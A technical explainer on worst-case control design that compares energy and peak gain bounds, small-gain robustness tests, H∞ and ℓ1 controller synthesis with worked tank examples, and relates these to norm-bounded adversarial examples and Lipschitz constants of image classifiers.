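The inequality in step 2 also gives a weak limit on the output's peak. If the disturbance never exceeds M, the output after T steps is at most γ·M·√T, since at worst a single step carries all the output energy allowed so far. This limit keeps growing with T, whereas Boyd and Doyle's limit of (2n + 1)·γ·M stays fixed and is lower once T exceeds (2n + 1)², or nine steps for a one-state filter.

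Average power also has technical defects as a measure of size. Every signal with finite energy has an RMS value of zero, however high its peak, whereas a true norm is zero only for the zero signal. The long-run average also need not exist, even for the sum of two signals that both have one. Suppose u is always 1, and v switches between +1 and −1 in blocks, each twice as long as the last. Both signals have a power of 1, but their sum is either 2 or 0, and the running average of its square keeps swinging between about 1.33 and 2.67.

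One can repair the definition by using the upper limit of the running average, which is the highest level to which the average keeps returning. The upper limit always exists, though it may be infinite. The bound on the output still holds, because the inequality in step 2 holds for every T.

### Errors in the model

So far the disturbance has come from outside the system. An error in the plant model has much the same effect, except that the system generates the disturbance from its own signals. Suppose the true plant differs from the model by an unknown part Δ, which takes a signal v from the loop and adds its output w to the loop. The rest of the loop, M, feeds w back into v. With an outside signal d, the equations are v = d + Mw and w = Δv.

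Measure the size of all signals in the same norm, and write g_M and g_Δ for the corresponding gains. Then the size of v is at most the size of d plus g_M·g_Δ times the size of v. If the product g_M·g_Δ is below 1, solving for v gives

size of v ≤ (size of d)/(1 − g_M·g_Δ).

The small-gain theorem guarantees that the loop is stable if the errors have an energy gain of at most δ and δ times the energy gain of M is below 1. The same is true with peak gain instead of energy gain in both places.

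**When the energy condition is necessary.** If the product reaches 1, some time-invariant error of the allowed size destabilises the loop. M amplifies a sinusoid at its worst frequency by g_M. If the error scales that sinusoid by 1/g_M and returns it in phase, the sinusoid circulates forever. An all-pass filter multiplied by a constant can do this, since a (which may now be negative) and the sign of the constant set the delay at the chosen frequency. *Robust Stability of Sampled-Data Systems Under Possibly Unstable Additive/Multiplicative Perturbations* (Hagiwara and Araki, 1998) extends the result to digital controllers on continuous-time plants, where the errors may vary periodically.

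The peak condition is necessary when the error is allowed to change over time. Dahleh and Ohta (1988) treated this case in *A necessary and sufficient condition for robust BIBO stability*. BIBO (bounded input, bounded output) stability means that every bounded disturbance produces a bounded output. The condition is necessary because a time-varying error can store one value of v and return it for a long block of steps, scaled by δ and with a chosen sign at each step. The peak gain of this error is δ. With the right signs, it applies the worst peak-bounded disturbance to M, and by the end of the block v has been multiplied by nearly δ times the peak gain of M. The error then stores the new value and repeats the process. If the product of δ and the peak gain of M exceeds 1 and the blocks are long enough, v grows without limit. An error with fixed behaviour cannot in general produce this sequence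 of signs.

Three loops show how the tests can disagree. In two of them, M is the all-pass filter with a = 0.9. The "late" error returns half of v one step later. The "held" error stores v at the end of each block of 50 steps. It returns half of that value throughout the next block, with the sign reversed at the last step.

| M | Error | Product of energy gains | Product of peak gains | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
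| All-pass filter | late | 0.5 | 1.4 | stable |
| All-pass filter | held | 3.5 | 1.4 | unstable |
| One-step delay | held | 3.5 | 0.5 | stable |

The late error passes the energy test but fails the peak test, and the loop is stable. In the second loop, v grows by about 39 per cent with each block. The third loop passes only the peak test. A held value can have a high energy gain because one step of input becomes 50 steps of output, even though each output step is at most half the size of the input.

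The third case cannot arise if M and the error are linear, do not change over time and each have one input and one output. Their energy gains are then no larger than their peak gains, so any loop that passes the peak test also passes the energy test. The energy test is the better choice for an error known to be of this kind. The peak test is useful when the error may switch or hold values, or when the engineer knows only a limit on its output at each instant.

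### Several errors at once

Real plants have errors in several places, for example one in each motor. Lumping them into a single Δ allows every error to react to every signal, which makes the test needlessly strict. Khammash and Pearson (1991), in *Performance robustness of discrete-time systems with structured uncertainty*, found the exact stability condition for separate errors with bounded peak gain, provided that the errors may be nonlinear or vary over time. In *Robustness Synthesis for Discrete-time Systems with Structured Uncertainty* (1991), they express it using a matrix of the peak gains from each error's output to each error's input. If every error has a peak gain of at most 1, the loop is stable exactly when the matrix's spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1.

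Suppose the path from the second of two errors to the first has a peak gain of 4, the path back has a peak gain of 0.2, and neither error affects its own input. The lumped test fails because the overall peak gain is 4. But the loop is stable, because a signal that goes round both paths shrinks to at most 0.8 of its size. The spectral radius is therefore √0.8, or about 0.89, which is below 1.

The corresponding problem is harder for energy-bounded errors. The exact test for errors that do not change over time uses the structured singular value, but engineers usually use an upper bound on it instead. Meinsma, Iwasaki and Fu showed in *When Is (D,G)-Scaling Both Necessary and Sufficient* that a well-known bound of this type is exact for certain linear errors that vary over time.

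Stability alone does not tell the engineer how large the output can get. Balakrishnan and Boyd use Khammash and Pearson's condition to calculate the worst peak gain over all allowed errors. With a single error of peak gain at most 1, an outside disturbance of size 1 reaches the error's input with a peak of at most g₁. The error's own effect comes back to its input with a gain of g₂, which must be below 1, so the peak there is at most g₁/(1 − g₂). If g₃ is the gain from the error to the output and g₀ the gain from disturbance to output without any error, the worst peak gain is

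g₀ + g₃·g₁/(1 − g₂).

With g₀ = 2, g₁ = g₃ = 1 and g₂ = 0.5, the model error doubles the worst peak from 2 to 4. Balakrishnan and Boyd describe their errors as time-invariant, whereas Khammash and Pearson's condition is exact for errors that may be nonlinear or vary over time. If the error is time-invariant, the formula still gives an upper limit, but the true worst peak can be lower.

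## Keeping a system inside hard limits

A tank that overflows even once has failed, however well the controller kept its average level. For a hard limit like this, the engineer needs a bound on the state at every step, and can derive one from either an energy bound or a peak bound on the disturbance.

Let x be the deviation of a tank's level from normal, and suppose that a tenth of the deviation disappears in each step:

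x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + w_t, starting from x = 0.

After a unit impulse in w, the state takes the values 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. These values sum to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and their squares sum to 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

- If |w_t| never exceeds 1, the peak gain of 10 keeps |x| below 10 forever. A constant push of 1 brings the level as close to 10 as one likes.
- If the total energy of w is at most E, the energy-to-peak gain gives |x| ≤ √(5.26·E) = 2.29√E.

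Suppose the engineer knows only that a disturbance of size up to 1 may last for 100 steps. An energy bound must be E = 100 to cover this, which makes the limit 22.9 instead of 10. This bound also allows disturbances that will never occur. The worst of them grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per step and reaches a size of 4.36 at the last step.

The energy bound is the better choice for a single disturbance of size 4. Setting E = 16 covers it and gives a limit of 9.2, while a peak bound must allow a disturbance of size 4 at every step, which gives a limit of 40.

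### Invariant sets

The limit of 10 also follows from a single step. If |x_t| ≤ 10 and |w_t| ≤ 1, then |x_{t+1}| ≤ 9 + 1 = 10, so a state between −10 and 10 stays there. This interval is an invariant set, a region the system cannot leave under any admissible disturbance. A shorter interval around zero is not invariant, because a push of 1 at its edge moves the state out.

Under the energy bound, the interval from −22.9 to 22.9 is not invariant in this sense. If the state is at 22.9 and the disturbance still has its full energy of 100, one blow of 10 takes the state to 30.6. From rest this cannot happen, because reaching 22.9 uses up the whole budget. The engineer therefore has to track the remaining energy e_t along with the state. Multiplying out gives

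0.19x² + w² − 0.19(0.9x + w)² = (0.19x − 0.9w)² ≥ 0.

Each disturbance reduces the remaining energy e_t by w_t², so the sum 0.19x_t² + e_t never increases. The sum starts at E, which again gives |x_t| ≤ √(E/0.19) = 2.29√E. The invariant set consists of pairs of state and remaining energy.

### Computing an H∞ controller

H∞ design uses the same kind of bookkeeping for the output's energy. For a candidate gain γ, the engineer looks for a quadratic function V(x), zero at rest and positive elsewhere, such that

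V(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t) ≤ γ²·|w_t|² − |y_t|².

Adding this up from rest shows that the output y has at most γ² times the energy of the disturbance. For the tank, take y = x and V(x) = p·x². In the tightest case, the worst w turns the inequality into an equality, and p satisfies

p² − (0.19γ² + 1)·p + γ² = 0.

This is a Riccati equation, a quadratic equation whose unknown is a matrix when there are several states. It has a real solution with p < γ² only if γ ≥ 10, so the tank's energy gain is 10.

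In controller design, the feedback gain K is also unknown. Peet's lecture notes express the condition for u = Kx as a nonlinear matrix inequality. Li, Kolmanovsky and Chen (2024), in *Data-Driven Predictive Control With Adaptive Disturbance Attenuation For Constrained Systems*, write V(x) = xᵀPx and switch to the unknowns Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ. For a known plant, the inequality is then linear in the unknowns, so standard convex solvers can handle it. The solution gives a fixed gain K = YQ⁻¹, so the controller needs only the current state. The problem's size depends on the number of states and inputs, not on how long the system takes to settle.

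If the system starts from rest, V(x_t) never exceeds γ²E, so V also confines the state to an ellipsoid. For the tank with γ = 10, the equation gives p = 10 and a state limit of 3.16√E, which is looser than the true limit of 2.29√E. With γ = 20, p is 71.4 and the limit falls to 2.37√E, so the certificate with the smallest energy gain does not give the tightest limit on the state.

### ℓ1 control as a linear program

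To minimise the peak gain, one can take the closed-loop responses as the unknowns, as Anderson and colleagues do. Let Φx(k) be the state k steps after a unit kick and Φu(k) the control command at that moment. For a plant x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, they must satisfy

Φx(1) = I and Φx(k+1) = A·Φx(k) + B·Φu(k),

where I is the identity matrix. Anderson and colleagues prove for a finite number of steps that every pair of responses satisfying the plant's equations comes from some linear controller. One recovers this controller by arranging the responses in two large matrices and multiplying the control matrix by the inverse of the state matrix.

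Give the tank a pump, so that x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t + w_t, and suppose that |w_t| ≤ 1 and the pump cannot deliver more than 0.5 in either direction. Write a_k for the state response and b_k for the pump response. The program is:

1. Minimise s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N.
2. Require −s_k ≤ a_k ≤ s_k, so that each s_k is at least |a_k|.
3. Require −r_k ≤ b_k ≤ r_k and r_1 + … + r_N ≤ 0.5, so that the pump stays within its range.
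4. Require a_1 = 1 and a_{k+1} = 0.9a_k + b_k.
5. Require a_{N+1} = 0, and set all later responses to zero.

Every line is linear, and the last one truncates an infinite list of unknowns to N steps. Any solution still gives a valid guarantee, because a controller can produce the truncated response exactly. A larger N can only improve the optimum.

If N is too small, the program may have no solution. Cancelling what remains of the kick after N steps requires a pump response of at least 0.9^N, which for N = 6 is 0.53, above the allowed 0.5. With N = 7, the program has a solution, and the best bound is |x| ≤ 5. No controller can guarantee a smaller bound, because the pump can remove at most 0.5 of a constant push of 1, and the remaining 0.5 raises the level towards 5. The simple rule u = −0.1x gives the same guarantee.

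Systems that settle slowly may need a large N, and the number of unknowns grows in proportion to N. A large enough N does give the exact optimum for some plants with one disturbance and one output to be kept small. Diaz-Bobillo and Dahleh (1991), in *State Feedback l1-Optimal Controllers can be Dynamic*, recall an earlier theorem that the optimal response of such a plant has finite length if no relevant zero lies on the unit circle. With a second output, such as the control effort, the exact solution generally has infinitely many non-zero terms.

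### How much memory the best linear controller needs

An H∞ controller that measures the full state needs no memory, but Diaz-Bobillo and Dahleh found that an ℓ1 controller can need it even with the same measurements. Their example is a family of three-state plants with a parameter κ, where the disturbance enters alongside the control command. The output's response to an impulse disturbance always begins with 1. Written as a power series in the delay variable z, the response must also be zero at every root of κz² − 2.5z + 1 inside the unit circle.

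| κ | Best response to a kick | Peak gain | States in the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1, −2.5, 3.5 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, −1.32, 0, 0, 1.88 | 4.21 | 2 |
| 1.51 | 1, −1.49, nine zeros, 0.58 | 3.07 | 9 |
| just below 1.5 | 1, −1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

A fixed gain on three states can produce a finite response of at most three steps. For κ = 1.51, the best response ends at step 12, so the controller needs nine states of its own to store information about the kick. As κ falls towards 1.5, the last correction comes later and later, and the required number of states grows without limit. This happens because a root close to z = 1 requires the terms of the response to nearly cancel. The worked plant in an earlier section behaved the same way when it had to eliminate a constant disturbance. Once κ falls below 1.5, the root is outside the unit circle and the constraint disappears.

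The extra memory can lower the peak gain substantially. For κ = 1.51, the fixed gain that ends the response after three steps gives a peak gain of 1 + 2.5 + 1.51 = 5.01, compared with 3.07 for the optimal controller.

These controllers can also arise when the problem penalises control effort. For κ = 2, Diaz-Bobillo and Dahleh added the control command as a second output and minimised the larger of the original output's peak gain and a tenth of the command's. The optimal controller still had two states. The command's peak gain fell from 64.3 to 42.7, while the original output's rose only from 4.21 to 4.27.

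### Nonlinear controllers without memory

The need for memory comes from requiring the controller to be linear. Shamma developed an algorithm for designing nonlinear controllers in *Construction of nonlinear feedback for l1-optimal control* (1994) and *Optimization of the l-induced norm under full state feedback* (1996). The algorithm constructs a suitable subset of the state space, and the resulting controllers use only the current state and come close to the optimum.

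The tank example shows how such a set leads to a controller. The test of whether the level can stay within 4.5 starts with the interval from −4.5 to 4.5. The first round keeps only the states from which some pump command brings the next state back into the interval for every admissible disturbance. These states satisfy 0.9|x| − 0.5 + 1 ≤ 4.5, or |x| ≤ 4.44. The interval is now shorter, so the test must be repeated, and after 21 rounds no states are left, which makes a limit of 4.5 impossible. For a limit of 5.5, the first round removes no states, so the interval is invariant. Repeatedly halving the range between 4.5 and 5.5 leads to the lowest achievable limit, which is 5.

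Any rule that keeps the next state in the invariant interval is now acceptable. One choice is u = −0.9x, cut off at ±0.5. Both it and the linear rule u = −0.1x guarantee |x| ≤ 5, but the cut-off rule handles weaker disturbances better. If |w| never exceeds 0.5, the cut-off rule keeps |x| within 0.5, while the linear rule lets it approach 2.5.

In *Attenuation of Persistent L∞-Bounded Disturbances for Nonlinear Systems*, Lu and Doyle (1995) extend the method to nonlinear systems in continuous time. They look for a closed set that contains the rest state and in which the output stays within its limit. No admissible disturbance may drive the state outwards at any point on the set's boundary. If the disturbance enters the equations linearly, such a set exists exactly when the output of the system, started from rest, stays within the limit. They search for the smallest possible limit by bisection,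 as in the tank example.

According to earlier work, a nonlinear controller can sometimes achieve a strictly smaller worst-case peak than any linear one. The difficulty is computing the set. For a plant with a single state it is an interval, but for a linear plant with several states it is usually a polytope, and each round of the computation can add faces.

### Ellipsoids and their loose bounds

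Ellipsoids are much easier to compute than polytopes, and they give an upper bound on the peak gain. *Computing Bounds on L∞-induced Norm for Linear Time Invariant Systems* (Abdelraouf, Immanuel and Feron, 2022) describes the standard method for continuous time. For a fixed rate α, a matrix inequality tests whether the state can leave a given ellipsoid under disturbances of size at most 1. Among the ellipsoids that pass, the method selects the one with the smallest maximum output. Repeating this for different values of α and taking the lowest result gives a bound called the star norm.

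The star norm, which bounds the peak gain, can be close to the true gain or far above it. For a well-damped system with two states, the star norm was 0.354 and the true peak gain was 0.318. For a lightly damped system, the values were 4.63 and 4.31. The bound was loosest, at 10.46, for a stiff system, which combines a slow state with one that reacts 100 times faster.

Abdelraouf and colleagues give 3.04 as the exact peak gain of the stiff system, but this is too high for the matrices they print. The impulse response is e^(−t) − 200e^(−100t), and the absolute areas of its two terms are 1 and 2, so the peak gain cannot exceed 3. Integrating the absolute value of the response gives 2.88. The star norm is therefore too high by a factor of 3.6, slightly more than the factor calculated from their own figures.

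The bound is loose because it uses one rate α for all states. The slow state requires α to be below 2, and the best value is about 1.9. At that rate, the ellipsoid gives a bound of 5.2 on the fast state, although that state can never exceed 1.

Abdelraouf and colleagues reduced the bound to 5.77 by applying the test to products of the states, such as x₁² and x₁x₂. They reduced it further to 3.04, about 6 per cent above the value of 2.88, by integrating the impulse response directly over the first 0.05 seconds and using the refined test only for the rest.

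A designer who minimises the star norm can therefore end up with a controller that is far from ℓ1 optimal. The limit it guarantees is still valid, though it may be looser than necessary.

### Predictive control with an energy budget

Li and colleagues keep the energy bound and add hard limits to H∞ control. They have in mind gusts, power outages and temporary sensor failures.

The design uses the ellipsoid from the H∞ calculation. If the total disturbance energy is at most σ, V(x) never exceeds its starting value plus γ²σ, so the state stays inside the ellipsoid. An optimization program searches for the feedback gain with the smallest γ for which the whole ellipsoid lies within the limits on states and commands.

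Solving the program once gives a fixed gain. Li and colleagues also propose solving it again at each step, using the measured state and the latest forecast of the remaining energy, and applying the new gain for one step. This is a form of model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly solves an optimisation problem and applies the first part of the answer. Changing the gain often could destroy the overall H∞ guarantee, so they add a constraint that limits how much V may increase when the gain changes.

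The design uses recorded data instead of the plant's equations, and requires the matrix inequality to hold for every plant that could have produced the data. In the numerical example, the plant has three states, and the data consist of 100 transitions with disturbances of size at most 0.01. The second state must not exceed 1, the command must not exceed 0.5, and the energy budget is 0.01.

Both new designs stayed within the limits, but an H∞ controller designed from the same data without accounting for the limits exceeded the one on the command. The initial γ was large because the state began near the limits. The fixed gain kept γ at that level, while the repeatedly updated gain lowered it as the state moved away from the limits. Each update took an average of 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

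Li and colleagues prove that the program remains solvable if each new forecast is no larger than the previous one minus the energy just used. If more energy arrives than forecast, the limits are no longer guaranteed, and the program may have no solution. In the tank without a pump, for example, a forecast of 4 guarantees |x| ≤ 4.59. A steady push of 1 uses up this budget in four steps, and if it continues, the level reaches 4.69 two steps later, above the bound.

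If the program becomes unsolvable, Li and colleagues suggest treating the size of the ellipsoid as another unknown. This makes the problem nonconvex, but a branch-and-bound search over that one variable can handle it. The search may still find no solution, and the example does not test this method because its disturbances stay within the energy budget. The simulation also subtracts the exact energy of each disturbance from the budget, whereas a real controller cannot measure the disturbance and, without the plant's equations, can only estimate its energy. Li and colleagues leave persistent disturbances of bounded size to future work.

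### Designing for energy and peak together

An engineer may want a small energy gain for one output and a strict peak limit for another. *Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time* (Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that can minimise the energy gain, the energy-to-peak gain, the peak gain or a combination of them. The algorithm also allows for errors in the plant model and describes them with quadratic inequalities between the signals entering and leaving the uncertain part.

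The algorithm alternates between solving two convex problems. In the first, it keeps the controller fixed and looks for the best proof of the controller's worst-case gain. In the second, it keeps part of that proof fixed and improves the controller. The proven bound never gets worse from one round to the next, but the algorithm may stop before it reaches the best possible controller.

Schwenkel and colleagues tested it on a plant with two uncertain parameters and designed one controller for each gain. In the table, the upper end of each range is the proven bound, and the lower end is the worst case that a numerical search found. Here, the peak of a signal with several components is the largest Euclidean length it reaches.

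| Controller designed for | Energy gain | Energy-to-peak gain | Peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy gain | 37.46–37.47 | 35.74 | 59.73–68.73 |
| Energy-to-peak gain | 42.81–42.88 | 34.07 | 57.27–64.28 |
| Peak gain | 46.27–46.29 | 34.30–34.41 | 49.69–54.30 |

The ranges for the peak gain are wide, so the true worst cases remain uncertain. The controller designed for peak gain is still clearly better on that measure, because its peak gain is proven to be at most 54.30, while the search found a peak gain of 59.73 for the H∞ controller. But its energy gain is about 23 per cent higher. Its energy-to-peak gain is at most 1 per cent above the best value, so for this plant the choice of controller matters little for limiting the output's peak under disturbances of bounded energy.

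The second example is a motor that turns a load through a flexible shaft. The load's inertia can be anywhere between 5 and 15, and neither the motor command nor the twisting force in the shaft may exceed 1 in scaled units. The design minimises the sum of the energy gain to the tracking error and the energy-to-peak gains to the command and the twisting force. After about ten rounds of 12.6 seconds each, the sum was at most 3.53. The controller had 17 states, and reducing it to seven by a standard method gave a bound of 3.52.

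In simulations of a 90-degree turn with noisy measurements, this controller stayed within both limits for all the plants shown. A controller designed without accounting for model errors performed better on the nominal plant but broke the limits on some of the others. The evidence that the hard limits hold in this example comes from the simulations rather than from the bound of 3.52, which applies to a sum of gains. An energy-to-peak gain limits the command or the force only once the engineer has fixed the energy of the input.

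## A linear classifier under two norm balls

An image classifier assigns a picture, given as a list of pixel values, to one of several classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. An attacker who may alter every value slightly can often change the assigned class without a person noticing any difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and the alteration plays the role of the disturbance in worst-case design. The permitted alterations usually form a norm ball, which contains every change whose size in a chosen norm is at most a radius ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the radius as part of the robustness specification and warns that neither the ℓ2 nor the ℓ∞ norm perfectly models human perception.

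Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the ℓ∞ ball by the precision of the sensor. A digital image often stores each pixel in 8 bits and discards anything smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its output when every pixel changes by less than that. The same reasoning gave a peak bound for the rounding error of a digital scale. Yet changing each pixel by about 1/255 of the range made GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, misclassify a photograph.

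### The largest drop in the score

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel x_i by a weight w_i, adds the products and a constant to get a score, and assigns the class by the score's sign. Suppose a positive score is correct. Changing the picture by v changes the score by w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d·v_d, which the attacker wants to make as negative as possible.

- **ℓ∞ ball.** No pixel may change by more than ε, so no term can be lower than −ε|w_i|. The choice v_i = −ε·sign(w_i) reaches this limit in every pixel at once, and the score drops by ε‖w‖₁.
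- **ℓ2 ball.** The squared changes may sum to at most ε². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the score drops by at most ε‖w‖₂, and v = −εw/‖w‖₂ achieves this.
- **ℓ1 ball.** The absolute changes may sum to at most ε. The attacker spends all of it on the pixel with the largest weight, and the score drops by ε times that weight.

In each case the damage depends on the dual norm of the weights: if the attack is bounded in the ℓp norm, the dual is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives the best attack for every p from 2 upwards. For a linear score, this attack changes each pixel in proportion to |w_i|^(q−1). At p = 2 the changes are proportional to the weights. As p grows, the exponent approaches zero, and in the limit all pixels with non-zero weight change by the same amount, which is the ℓ∞ attack.

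Goodfellow and colleagues introduced that sign attack. For a neural network, they replace the weights with the gradient, the rate at which the training loss changes with each pixel, which makes the attack approximate. The attack is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. Their logistic regression model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a sign attack of radius 0.25 raised this to 99 per cent.

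### An example with 784 pixels

These handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The table compares three sets of weights, all with ‖w‖₂ = 1.

| Weights | ‖w‖₁ | Drop under an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 | Drop under an ℓ2 ball of radius 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 weights of 1/28 | 28 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 49 weights of 1/7, the rest zero | 7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| One weight of 1, the rest zero | 1 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

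The smallest ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ ball has a radius of 2.8, because a change of 0.1 in all 784 pixels has an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × 28. When all the weights are equal, the two attacks are identical. When only one weight is nonzero, the ℓ2 attacker puts the whole 2.8 into that pixel. A change this large is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the last entry in the table overstates the danger unless the threat model also limits pixel values to this range.

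Random noise would not reveal the difference between the rows. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the score has a standard deviation of 0.1 for all three sets of weights. The sign attack, with changes of the same size, moves the score of the equal weights by 28 times that standard deviation because none of the changes' effects cancel.

### How each ball shapes the weights

In adversarial training, the learning algorithm fits the model to the worst permitted alteration of each training example. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, studied models that predict a number y instead of a class. The worst alteration always pushes the prediction further from y, so the squared error on one example becomes

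(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖_*)²,

where ‖w‖_* is the dual norm, ‖w‖₁ for ℓ∞ training and ‖w‖₂ for ℓ2 training. For weights with a fixed ℓ2 norm, ℓ∞ training therefore favours a few large weights, while ℓ2 training is indifferent to how the weight is spread.

The qualification about the fixed norm matters. If all 784 pixels carry the same signal, only the sum of the weights affects the prediction. When the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, ‖w‖₁ is 1 however the weight is divided among the pixels, so ℓ∞ training does not favor any division. But ‖w‖₂ falls from 1 for a single weight to 1/28 for equal weights, so ℓ2 training spreads the weight as evenly as possible.

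Two older statistical methods show the same tendencies. Lasso adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training error and sets many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression adds a multiple of ‖w‖₂² and shrinks the weights without removing them. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables each. As the radius varied, the weights from ℓ∞ training were almost indistinguishable from Lasso's. Those from ℓ2 training resembled ridge regression's, except that a large enough radius made them all zero. An earlier paper, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022), noted that the literature did not clearly state that ℓ∞ training gives sparse weights.

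When there are more weights than examples, many models fit the data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that for every radius below a threshold, adversarial training yields the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. Their bound on the extra error grows with the square root of the number of weights if the designer trains for ℓ2 and the attacker uses ℓ∞.

In classification, a confident model can escape the penalty. For a label y of +1 or −1, the logistic loss under attack is

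log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y·(w·x + b))).

Goodfellow and colleagues' printed formula has the wrong sign in front of ε‖w‖₁ when y = −1. If y·(w·x + b) is much larger than ε‖w‖₁, the loss is close to zero and the size of the weights has little effect on it. A Lasso-style penalty outside the logarithm does not fade in this way, so Goodfellow and colleagues regard it as more pessimistic than adversarial training.

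### One strong feature or many weak ones

Whether few weights are better also depends on the data. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) analysed a simple case with one strong feature and d weak ones, where the label is +1 or −1. The strong feature equals the label with a fixed probability and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

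Suppose d = 10,000, η = 0.02 and the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7 per cent of the time. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.04 moves the mean to −200 and cuts that accuracy to 2.3 per cent, but it cannot change the sign of the strong feature. An ℓ1 attack of radius 2 can reverse the strong feature, but it can lower the weak sum by at most 2.

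Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier resists both attacks in this example. The argument is short:

1. Start from class +1 and apply the ℓ∞ attack. The strong feature still looks like class +1, but the weak features now look like class −1.
2. Start from class −1 and apply the ℓ1 attack, reversing the strong feature. The result again has a strong feature typical of class +1 and weak features typical of class −1.
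3. The two kinds of input have the same distribution, so whatever the classifier answers is wrong for one of them. By symmetry this also holds with the classes exchanged, and the error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least one half.

A linear classifier that resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks also resists some ℓ2 attacks. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, derive the ℓ2 radius from the fact that only the corners of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls matter for a linear score. Dual norms give nearly the same radius. If a score of m keeps its sign under both attacks, then ‖w‖₁ is at most m/ε_∞ and the largest absolute weight is at most m/ε₁. The sum of squared weights cannot exceed the product of these two bounds, so the score also keeps its sign under any ℓ2 attack of radius below √(ε₁·ε_∞). For the usual radii on CIFAR-10, a set of small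 colour photographs, ε₁ is 12 and ε_∞ is 8/255, which gives 0.61. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the union of the two balls has a radius of only about 0.22.

### Attacks and control gains

The output of a linear control system at one instant is also a linear score, with the past disturbances w(t), w(t−1), w(t−2), … as inputs and the impulse response h(0), h(1), h(2), … as weights. An ℓ∞ attack therefore changes this score by ε times the peak gain, and an ℓ2 attack changes it by ε times the energy-to-peak gain. The sign attack is the sign-copying disturbance from control theory, applied to pixels instead of time steps.

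The H∞ norm corresponds to a different case, because it measures the energy of the output over all time and so depends on many outputs at once. If the outputs at successive steps are stacked into a list, the system can be written as a matrix acting on the list of disturbances, and each row gives one linear score. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) tabulates the largest amplification by a matrix for different pairs of norms, and four of the entries have counterparts in control.

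| Norm of the input change | Norm of the output change | Largest amplification by a matrix | Counterpart in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | largest ℓ1 norm of a row | peak gain |
| ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | largest ℓ2 norm of a row | energy-to-peak gain |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | largest singular value | energy gain (H∞ norm) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | NP-hard to compute | infinite unless the system never responds |

An ℓ2 attack is therefore not equivalent to H∞ control, because the attack specifies only which norm measures the input, while the H∞ norm also specifies which one measures the output. The two are easy to confuse because a classifier with a single score is a matrix with one row, whose largest singular value equals its ℓ2 norm. With more rows, the energy-to-peak gain and the largest singular value can differ. The earlier system with impulse response 1, 1, −1 has an energy-to-peak gain of 1.73 and an H∞ norm of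 2.24. The matrix for its first three steps has a largest singular value of 1.88, which rises towards the H∞ norm as the number of steps grows.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) correctly uses the peak gain when the attack and the signals in the loop have bounded peaks, and the H∞ norm when both are measured in the ℓ2 norm. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does derive H∞ control from an attacker with an ℓ2 budget, but it also sums the squared outputs over time.

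### Lipschitz constants of networks

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network corresponds to a gain. It is the largest ratio of the change in the output to the change in the input, over all pairs of inputs, and like a gain it depends on the norms used for the input and the output. If an attack of size ε can change each class score by at most Lε, it can shrink the winning class's lead by at most 2Lε, so it cannot change the predicted class if the lead is larger than that.

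An ordinary gain would not be enough, because it compares each input only with zero. Consider a function that is 0 up to x = 1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1.01 and then stays there. Its output never exceeds its input, so its gain is below 1, but its Lipschitz constant is 100. Control engineers call the Lipschitz constant the incremental gain. Kousoulidis and Forni (2022), in *Polyhedral Estimation of L1 and L∞ Incremental Gains of Nonlinear Systems*, compute upper bounds on it for systems with an internal state, using linear programming and polyhedral sets like those in ℓ1 control.

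The simplest bound on a network's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant multiplies the largest singular values of its layers, but it can be very loose. If one layer doubles the first input and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite, the pair leaves positive inputs unchanged. The Lipschitz constant is 1, but the bound is 4. Roth and colleagues found that training with a penalty on this kind of global bound hardly changed how strongly a network amplified small changes near real images. Penalizing the amplification at the images themselves reduced it markedly, as did adversarial training. They prove that this penalty and adversarial training coincide in the limiting case where the ball is so small that the network is linear inside it.

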